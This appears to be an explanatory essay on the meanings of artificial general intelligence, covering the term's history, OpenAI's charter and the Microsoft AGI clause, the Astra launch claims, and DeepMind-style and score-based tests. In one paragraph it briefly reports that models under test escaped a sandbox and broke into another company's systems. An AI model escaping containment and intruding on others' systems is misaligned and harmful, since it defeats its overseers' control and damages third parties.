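# What artificial general intelligence is: a product, an algorithm, or a long-running process

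## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what kind of thing does it name?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of task. A program that plays only chess is not AGI, however well it plays. People have long disagreed about how many kinds of task a machine must handle, and how well, to count as AGI. They also disagree, less prominently, about what kind of thing AGI would be. Some mean a system that a company builds and releases. Others mean a method of learning that somebody discovers, or a change that takes place over years through many people, machines and institutions.

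### Where the term came from

The goal of building a thinking machine is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last revised in February 2026, traces the goal to the founders of AI. Several large projects with that aim failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to programs for particular domains.

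The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems could qualify without being conscious or resembling a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

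The phrase did not spread from there. It arose again independently around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection of papers on ambitious AI projects, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls knowing that this title would cause trouble and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Legg's phrase also echoed the "general intelligence", or g factor, that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel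 learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

For a while the two titles overlapped. In August 2002, Voss's chapter for the collection, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), already used the abbreviation AGI and gave the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Sources disagree on the date of the finished book. Goertzel gives 2005, Wang gives 2006, and bibliographies give 2007.

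In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term for research that explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term, not for a machine. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, still defined AGI as a kind of research and development, and left the precise definition for the field to work out.

That field was small. About 40 researchers came to its first workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Annual conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop had revealed how many AI researchers were working towards general intelligence but keeping quiet about it for fear of their reputations. The organisers deliberately welcomed anyone with a serious approach, whether it rested on logic, brain science or probability theory. This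 helped the community grow, and also meant that its members didn't have to agree on what an AGI would be.

Not all outsiders liked the name. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to recover the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of researchers with narrower aims, and points out that some of their work later advanced machine intelligence.

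Companies then took over the term. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to making sure that AGI benefits everyone, and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's test, but leaves out military uses. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes a statement in which DeepMind describes its long-term aim as building general problem-solving systems "known as artificial general intelligence". Wang complains that since ChatGPT arrived, many people have treated AGI and large language models as the same thing, unaware that the term ever had other meanings.

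### Generality and level of performance

Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, is independent of how well it handles each one. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, because it does nothing else. The first language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any request a person could put into words. People often confuse generality with performance, so many who say "AGI" now mean a machine that surpasses humans at everything, which researchers call superintelligence.

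Range can mean the skills a system already has or the skills it could acquire. Someone who has memorised the answers to a thousand exams and someone who could study for any of them both have a claim to be called general, but only the second is prepared for a change of syllabus. For Voss, the mark of general intelligence was the ability to gain and improve knowledge and skills, not a large stock of them. OpenAI's definition concerns the work a system does, not how it came to be able to do it. Wang lists other readings, including the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve and the ability to solve every computable problem, which some formal definitions of intelligence adopt. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, count eight notions of generality in machine learning.

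Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that it doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners. Early AGI researchers partly agreed. Voss accepted that flexibility involves trade-offs, and that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its builders had also designed it to learn language and direct air traffic. Goertzel wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems can be more general than others. Gopnik's objection counts against the idea of a machine that is best at everything. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that some systems are more general than others, which is enough to distinguish a language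 model from a calculator.

### Models, harnesses, agents, and what counts as one

People also use "an AI" to refer to several things that engineers distinguish. A model is a trained neural network, made up of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights normally don't change after training. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot book anything or open a file.

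Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's model Astra booked a tennis court, among other errands. In rough outline, the harness for such a task sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a web browser. The model produces a text instruction to open a certain page. The harness opens the page and sends its contents back to the model, which produces another instruction. This repeats until the court is booked. The harness may also store notes so that the model can resume the task later. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal.

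Much of a harness is ordinary code. One speaker at the World Science Festival, a sceptic, described it as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, all part of classical programming, and credited such additions with most of the progress of the last couple of years. The speaker offered no measurement for this estimate, but if it is even partly right, someone who studies only the model is studying the wrong object, or only half of the right one.

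Philosophers call this sort of problem individuation, which means deciding what counts as one thing of a kind, where it ends and when it begins. Rivers are a familiar example. The Missouri joins the Mississippi near St. Louis, and above that point the Missouri is much longer. One could therefore call the whole channel from Montana to the Gulf of Mexico a single river and treat the upper Mississippi as a tributary. More measurements would not settle the matter, since nobody disputes the measurements. The choice still matters in practice, because treating the entire basin as one thing helps an engineer who worries about floods but is no use to a barge pilot.

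Firms also change over time, which makes it hard to say whether they are still the same firm. A shop may change its owner, staff and trade over forty years and remain one firm for tax purposes, though its customers would say the old shop closed long ago. "One AI" has at least as many possible meanings: the weights, a single running copy, the model with its harness, or a series of versions that replace one another.

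### Three views of what AGI is

Views on AGI fall roughly into three groups according to what kind of thing people think it is, though some people belong in more than one group. This grouping is not a standard taxonomy. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, for instance, classify definitions by the values built into them, such as whether economic usefulness counts and whether a machine must be able to act in the physical world.

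On the **product view**, AGI is a particular system that someone can complete, release and declare to be AGI. OpenAI's charter reflects this view. The company commits to trying to build AGI directly, and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building it first. That promise makes sense only if AGI is something a project can finish building.

On the **algorithm view**, AGI is a method or principle of general learning or reasoning that someone discovers and a machine then runs. The purest example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, a contributor to the original AGI book, devised as a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. No computer can run AIXI in full, so it could hardly be a product.

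The **process view** holds that AGI is something that goes on over time. It has two senses, which have little in common beyond that.

In one of them, the process is a single learner's development. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises an interview in which Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a version of this view. According to The Decoder, he wants to produce something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a system that knows rather little on release but can learn any profession and becomes competent through trial and error in the world. This goal fits the process view, although he dislikes the term AGI because it suggests to him a machine that can do everything at once. He remarks that a human being is not an AGI by this standard either.

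In the other sense, AGI refers to a change in a whole civilisation. The writer Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, argues that AGI is already arriving, though irregularly. Sun compares it with electricity, which took decades to spread, rather than with a nuclear weapon, which a country either has or lacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved partly towards this view. He told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed to him "like a moment in time". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, adds that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". The same document restates, in the charter's language, the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

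### The same evidence, different answers

When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, observers agreed on much of what its new model could do but disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Musser collected several of their answers within two weeks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thought it had arrived years before, since "we got AGI when we started to have language". Goertzel had been using the new model and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the early AGI community, was unimpressed because he thought a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

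Bach's complaint is the most revealing because no list of accomplishments can answer it. If AGI depends on the method of learning, a model that needs most of the internet to get started has the wrong method, whatever jobs it can later do. Conversely, suppose a laboratory built a small program that could learn as quickly as a bright child but had not yet learned anything. Someone who holds the algorithm view might well say that the laboratory had found AGI. The program would not yet meet OpenAI's definition, because it could not outperform anyone at any work. Sutskever would want to see how it did in its first few jobs. Sun, who expects that some company will one day declare AGI and that the outside world will look much the same as the day before, would not look to the laboratory to learn whether AGI had arrived.

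The definition of AGI matters in practice because governments have started to use the term in strategies and policies. Mitchell warns that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply, and Wang thinks it impossible to write one regulation that fits every definition in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the underlying problem an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. For example, a rule that requires a licence before anyone releases an AGI assumes that AGI is a product with an owner and a release date. The rule would do very little to control a method that anyone can read about and copy, and if AGI is a change spread across a whole economy, it is hard to say who would apply for the licence.

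## Is AGI a product that a company can finish and announce?

AI companies regularly finish and announce systems, each with a name, a release date and an owner whom customers can complain to or sue. On the product view, AGI will arrive in the same way. One practical advantage of this view is that an outsider can judge a finished system by what it does, much as the buyer of a lorry can check that it pulls the load without understanding the engine. Another is that somebody is answerable if the system fails. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the company's plans in these terms in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), saying that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for people to use at home and at work.

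An announcement is informative only if other people can tell whether it is true, so a good deal depends on the definition.

### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company did not say who would judge whether a system meets this definition, and whoever does will have to decide what each phrase means. The definition still sounds practical because it concerns work, which employers already measure and pay for.

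"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that someone has to steer at every step. But autonomy comes in degrees, and OpenAI did not say how long a system must work alone or how much supervision it may have. People also control how much autonomy a machine gets. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every prescription a machine writes, the machine is not highly autonomous in that hospital, even if the doctor never finds a mistake.

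The plural "systems" could mean a type of system that can do most jobs by itself, or a collection of specialised programs that together do most jobs. On the second reading, a company could reach AGI by building narrow software for one occupation after another.

Whether a system can "outperform humans", as OpenAI's charter requires, depends on which humans it is compared with. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* contains another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which has the same problem. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the system had to be smarter at, and what tools it could use. A system might draft contracts better than the average adult but worse than any lawyer, and since clients pay only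 lawyers to draft contracts, it should be compared with lawyers. Anyone judging this would also have to weigh quality against cost. It isn't obvious whether a program outperforms a bookkeeper if it makes slightly more errors at a hundredth of the price.

"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Counting occupations, hours or wages could give three different answers. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase favours productivity over things such as care and ethical judgement. The answer also varies by country. Software could reach the threshold in a country where most paid work happens at a computer long before it could in a country of small farms.

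It also varies over time. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the tasks machines take over become cheap, and people move to other tasks. Suppose that 60% of a country's spending on work goes to tasks that a new system does better than people. The system is AGI by the charter's definition. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90%, while spending on everything else stays the same. For every 100 it used to spend, the country now spends 6 on the first group of tasks and 40 on the rest, so the system leads in only 13% of the work by value. The system is as capable as before, but at the new prices it falls far short of the definition. In practice people would probably buy more of the cheap work, which would soften the effect. The judge would still have to choose whether to use the economy from before the system arrived or after.

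### The Microsoft clause

This matters little in a mission statement, which only has to give people a direction. It mattered more in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for almost seven years contained a clause that depended on whether AGI existed. Willison (2026) traced the clause's public wording from beginning to end in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

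In July 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. The obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but the company thought this would mean changing its focus, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Presumably the idea was to let an investor profit from everything OpenAI made along the way, but not from AGI itself, which was supposed to benefit all of humanity.

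OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one. When interests conflict like this, a contract needs a condition that both sides can recognise or an outsider can judge. The condition also has to be met on a particular date, because rights end on a date, and neither side should be able to meet it just by saying so. The charter's definition provided none of this. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the result, in which OpenAI pays its investors their capped return and carries on without them, and they have no legal recourse because they agreed to it.

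In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI by a profit figure in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, it would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion.

This is a sensible protection for investors, since they could not lose their rights before the technology could earn enough to pay them in full. But it has very little to do with intelligence, because a narrow system in a lucrative market could pass, and an extremely general one could fail if competitors drove its price down. The figure also did not remove the need for judgement. The test, as reported, was the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them and defend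 that forecast against a company that wanted a different one.

OpenAI (2025) announced a new arrangement that October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. The panel's agreement would end revenue sharing between OpenAI and Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired at the end of 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI made after AGI.

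The panel would decide, but OpenAI named no members and described no test in the announcement, so it remained unclear what they would be deciding. Elsewhere in the same deal, the companies used a condition that was much easier to apply. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Engineers can measure computing power, so a dispute over whether a model had crossed a threshold ought to be short.

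On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed the clause. Under the amendment, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap.

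OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement. Willison and The Verge both inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed to reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The only reasons OpenAI gave for the amendment were simplicity, flexibility and certainty, so any fuller explanation is partly guesswork.

Vagueness is probably only part of the explanation. Contracts often contain vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", and courts can interpret them because they have decided many earlier cases. A panel on AGI would have had no earlier cases to draw on, and its single decision would have had billions of dollars at stake. Timing probably mattered too. Two companies can leave an event undefined while both think it is far away, but by 2026 OpenAI's models were good enough that a declaration could have started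 a fight at any moment. A cap on the total and a final year of 2030 let both companies plan, and the end date doesn't depend on experts' judgment.

### What Brockman and Huang announced

When Brockman briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he could therefore talk about AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of the briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about the time of the briefing, and perhaps to Astra itself. He personally believed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but according to Fried he left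 users to decide whether Astra qualified.

Brockman was even vaguer in his Stratechery interview before the launch. He said that one of three models, the previous one, Astra or the next one, would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI's founders had once imagined that everyone would agree on when AGI had arrived, but Brockman said "it hasn't played out like that at all". When the interviewer asked whether Astra was a model release or a product release, he replied that the two blur together.

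Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he was responding to Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with another 400,000 on the way. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had made the same claim in March, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He had suggested then that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he had dismissed the milestone as senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks. AGI can't have arrived both in March and with a model that came out in September, unless the word meant something different each time.

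AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. That makes the claims hard to contradict. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh was asking whether Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, which is a far stricter standard than being able to do most paid work, so he and Brockman could both be right. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Siegler reads Brockman's remarks as marketing too. The two men making the claims had something to sell, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, but the claims would be untestable even if neither man had anything to gain.

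It was unclear which product the claims were about. Within days of the claims, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. AGI Society warned against using the abilities of several of a company's systems as evidence about one of them.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

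Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025, when an earlier OpenAI model set off a similar debate, that such announcements should not change anybody's plans. They do not think AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project, because people often talk about AGI as if a country or company could reach it in the same way.

The atomic bomb was a clear milestone because its success was observable and its impact was immediate. Once it had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its use helped end the Second World War quickly and changed relations between the great powers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither property. They see no level of capability at which something special happens, so there would be nothing to observe. People who disagree about whether a model is AGI may simply have different occupations in mind, because the gap between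 general ability and useful work varies so much between fields. The impact would not be immediate either, because firms must first build products around a model, train staff and reorganise, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take decades.

They conclude that people can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI. They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a developer has to define it by properties of the system, which are all the developer has to go on at release. Those properties don't determine the effects, which also depend on what people build around the system and what they allow it to do. So it is still undecided on release day whether the system will transform anything.

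OpenAI's charter definition avoids the gap by referring to effects directly, but this makes it hard to test whether a system meets the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan think that whether machines outperform people at most valuable work is a fact about the world, and that trying to establish it by testing a system in a laboratory is a category error. They give the example of medical research. No society should let a machine decide on its own to run large experiments on people, so no machine can do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

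Brockman concedes much of this with his remark about looking back in a couple of years. The argument is less effective against someone who cares about what a system can do rather than its effect on the economy. A buyer who wants to know whether a model can prepare a tax return can find out on the first day. The bomb also sets an unusually high standard for comparison. Hardly any other invention has been shown to work so suddenly and clearly, yet people still find it useful to say roughly when the telephone or the aeroplane began to work.

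In one recent case, AI models also had effects before firms had adopted them or any industry had reorganised around them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, and had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on the surroundings that people give it. They could reply that OpenAI had built an insecure sandbox and could have built a better one. This is fair, but it shows only that the harm was avoidable. The harm was still immediate, and it came from a capability that somebody could have tested for beforehand.

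### Imperfect triggers

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that AGI has no natural starting point, but people have to choose one anyway because contracts, laws and safety commitments all need a condition that triggers them. Recessions are a good comparison. In the United States, a committee of economists decides when a recession began, often many months afterwards, which is the kind of retrospective judgement Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The unemployed can't wait that long, so the law extends their benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set figure. That figure is somewhat arbitrary and sometimes wrong, but it is much better than nothing.

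OpenAI applied a trigger roughly like this to Astra. Under the company's safety rules, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach this threshold, Fried reports, the company slowed the release to add safety testing, and it later restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Applying the threshold also requires judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself while wanting to sell the model. Still, the threshold delayed a major product, whereas Brockman's statement about AGI didn't commit the company to any action.

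Brockman's statement also had no legal effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American pre-release review Brockman cited is voluntary and explicitly not a form of preclearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

A trigger can be less precise if little harm is done when it goes off at the wrong time. A safety threshold that is too sensitive usually leads to a few months of unnecessary testing, but a mistaken verdict under the Microsoft clause would have moved a fortune from one company to the other and could have been very hard to reverse. One can therefore consistently think that the companies were right to drop AGI from their contract and that a rough threshold is good enough for a safety rule.

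One argument for using AGI itself as the trigger for a rule is that narrow thresholds only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. A system might stay below the threshold for cybersecurity and every other listed danger, and still be able to do most of the work in an economy. A broad trigger would cover that case, but only if someone can tell when a system has reached AGI. A measurable stand-in such as computing power may work better, even though it tracks ability loosely. Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning of one specific development, AI that improves itself in a runaway loop. They add that definitions of AGI would not help with this, because AGI and runaway self-improvement could each occur without the other.

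OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, typically when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to be decided case by case, and the typical condition is a forecast about an event that the company has never defined precisely. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, the promise has lapsed, because no rival can get there first. If he is wrong, a rival might already meet the condition but would have no agreed way to show it. In the principles he published in April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, Altman neither defined AGI nor repeated the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't specify what would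 trigger such a period.

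## Can a test decide whether a system is AGI?

OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't include a way to check whether a system meets it. Other researchers have tried to provide one by writing threshold definitions, under which a system is AGI once it passes a stated mark. Anyone writing such a definition has to decide which tasks to include, whom to compare the system with, and how to combine many results into one verdict.

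### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

The best-known attempt is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. It reviews nine earlier ideas of AGI and replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. Generality is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

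| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
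| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so a tester would compare a machine's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches on most tasks, however well it does on its best ones. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the competent level, but it was much weaker at mathematics and unreliable about facts, so Morris and colleagues called it an "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's charter described something nearer to "Exceptional AGI". Their September 2025 revision still listed no general system above "Emerging AGI".

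Tests for AGI measure what a system can do, not what people have used it for. Kapoor and Narayanan object that no laboratory test can show whether machines outperform people at most valuable work. Morris and colleagues avoid this objection by asking only whether a system could do the work, since a law that forbids it to practise medicine, for example, doesn't change its ability to do so.

They also put autonomy in a separate table, with six levels that run from a human doing everything to an AI acting on its own. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users choose how much to allow. A prescribing machine that needs a doctor's signature would therefore keep its level of AGI but have low autonomy. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" could exclude that machine from being AGI. They guessed that fully autonomous personal assistants would need an exceptional AGI or better,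 which now looks doubtful because agents that book tennis courts are already fairly close to being such assistants.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tests for their grid, because they thought many groups should help choose the tasks. They also hesitated to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people fail at some things and are still generally intelligent.

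The same system can receive different AGI ratings depending on what "most tasks" means. Suppose testers agree on 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 55 of them, falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles on another 30, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 15. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is an exceptional AGI, or level 4. If it means 80%, the system is competent, and if it means 90%, the system is only emerging, or level 1.

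Showing that a system has not reached a level should be easier. According to Morris and colleagues, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Toby Walsh argued this way when he predicted that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do. But if the pass mark is below 100%, the critic has to find many failures, because a system can pass despite a few silly ones.

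Another criticism is that the grid's columns classify a system only as narrow or general, although *generality* in the text is a range of tasks, which could be wider or narrower. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) raised this objection and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Five levels would describe systems better, but someone would still have to decide which level counts as AGI.

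### A profile instead of a verdict

In March 2026 a second group at Google DeepMind, including Morris and two of her earlier co-authors, proposed a way to do the testing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

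Testers would first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, kept private so that the answers could not have been in its training data. An outside party would audit the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and calculate what percentage of them the system beat on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of error, partly because an AI system can give very different answers to the same question on different tries.

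The comparison group is easier to match than the skilled adults in the 2023 scheme, so a system could have an impressive profile and still fall short of "Competent AGI".

Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people on any one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. But even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, they say, because no sample of people captures everything humans can do. They name no profile that would count as AGI. They also published no results, only the profiles of three imaginary systems, because good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were largely missing.

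### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

The ten abilities, worth 10 points each, come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many different mental tests and looking at which results rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow it. The test items are often simple. In one, the system has to supply the missing letter in "do_r", and in another it has to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Anyone can put such questions to a system and grade the answers by hand.

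| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These figures are out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so Astra and its contemporaries have no official scores. The most informative row is the one with two zeros, which means that neither model could learn something from a user and keep it. Developers worked around this by feeding long records of past conversations back into the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that one strength is used to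 cover for a weakness. They argue that this workaround becomes too expensive and unwieldy over days or weeks.

The zeros also make the overall score depend on how the ten scores are averaged. Suppose a later system scores 100% on nine abilities but still 0% on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, adds the ten scores and divides by ten, which gives 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives 0% because one score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares these two means with the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, and with the lowest score alone.

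| Scores on the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 10 |
| All ten at 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Using the arithmetic mean implies that abilities can make up for one another, so that ten more points in mathematics are worth as much as ten more in memory. Fourati thinks this is wrong, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting storage. Someone who can't form new memories is severely disabled, even if they are good at algebra. The geometric mean reflects this dependence better, but it treats a score of zero as a complete absence of the ability, when it may only mean that the test had no easy questions. If the testers added a few, the system in the first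 row might get 1% for memory, and its overall score would rise from 0 to 63.

Fourati's geometric mean depends heavily on what replaces the zeros. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, and reports 16. If that number were a million times smaller, the result would be about 4. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of means, from arithmetic to harmonic, and gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

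Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice, and it affects the total. Two of the ten, storage and retrieval, concern long-term memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them into one ability and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 instead of 57. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead, as it would for a system that scored 90% but had no long-term storage. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

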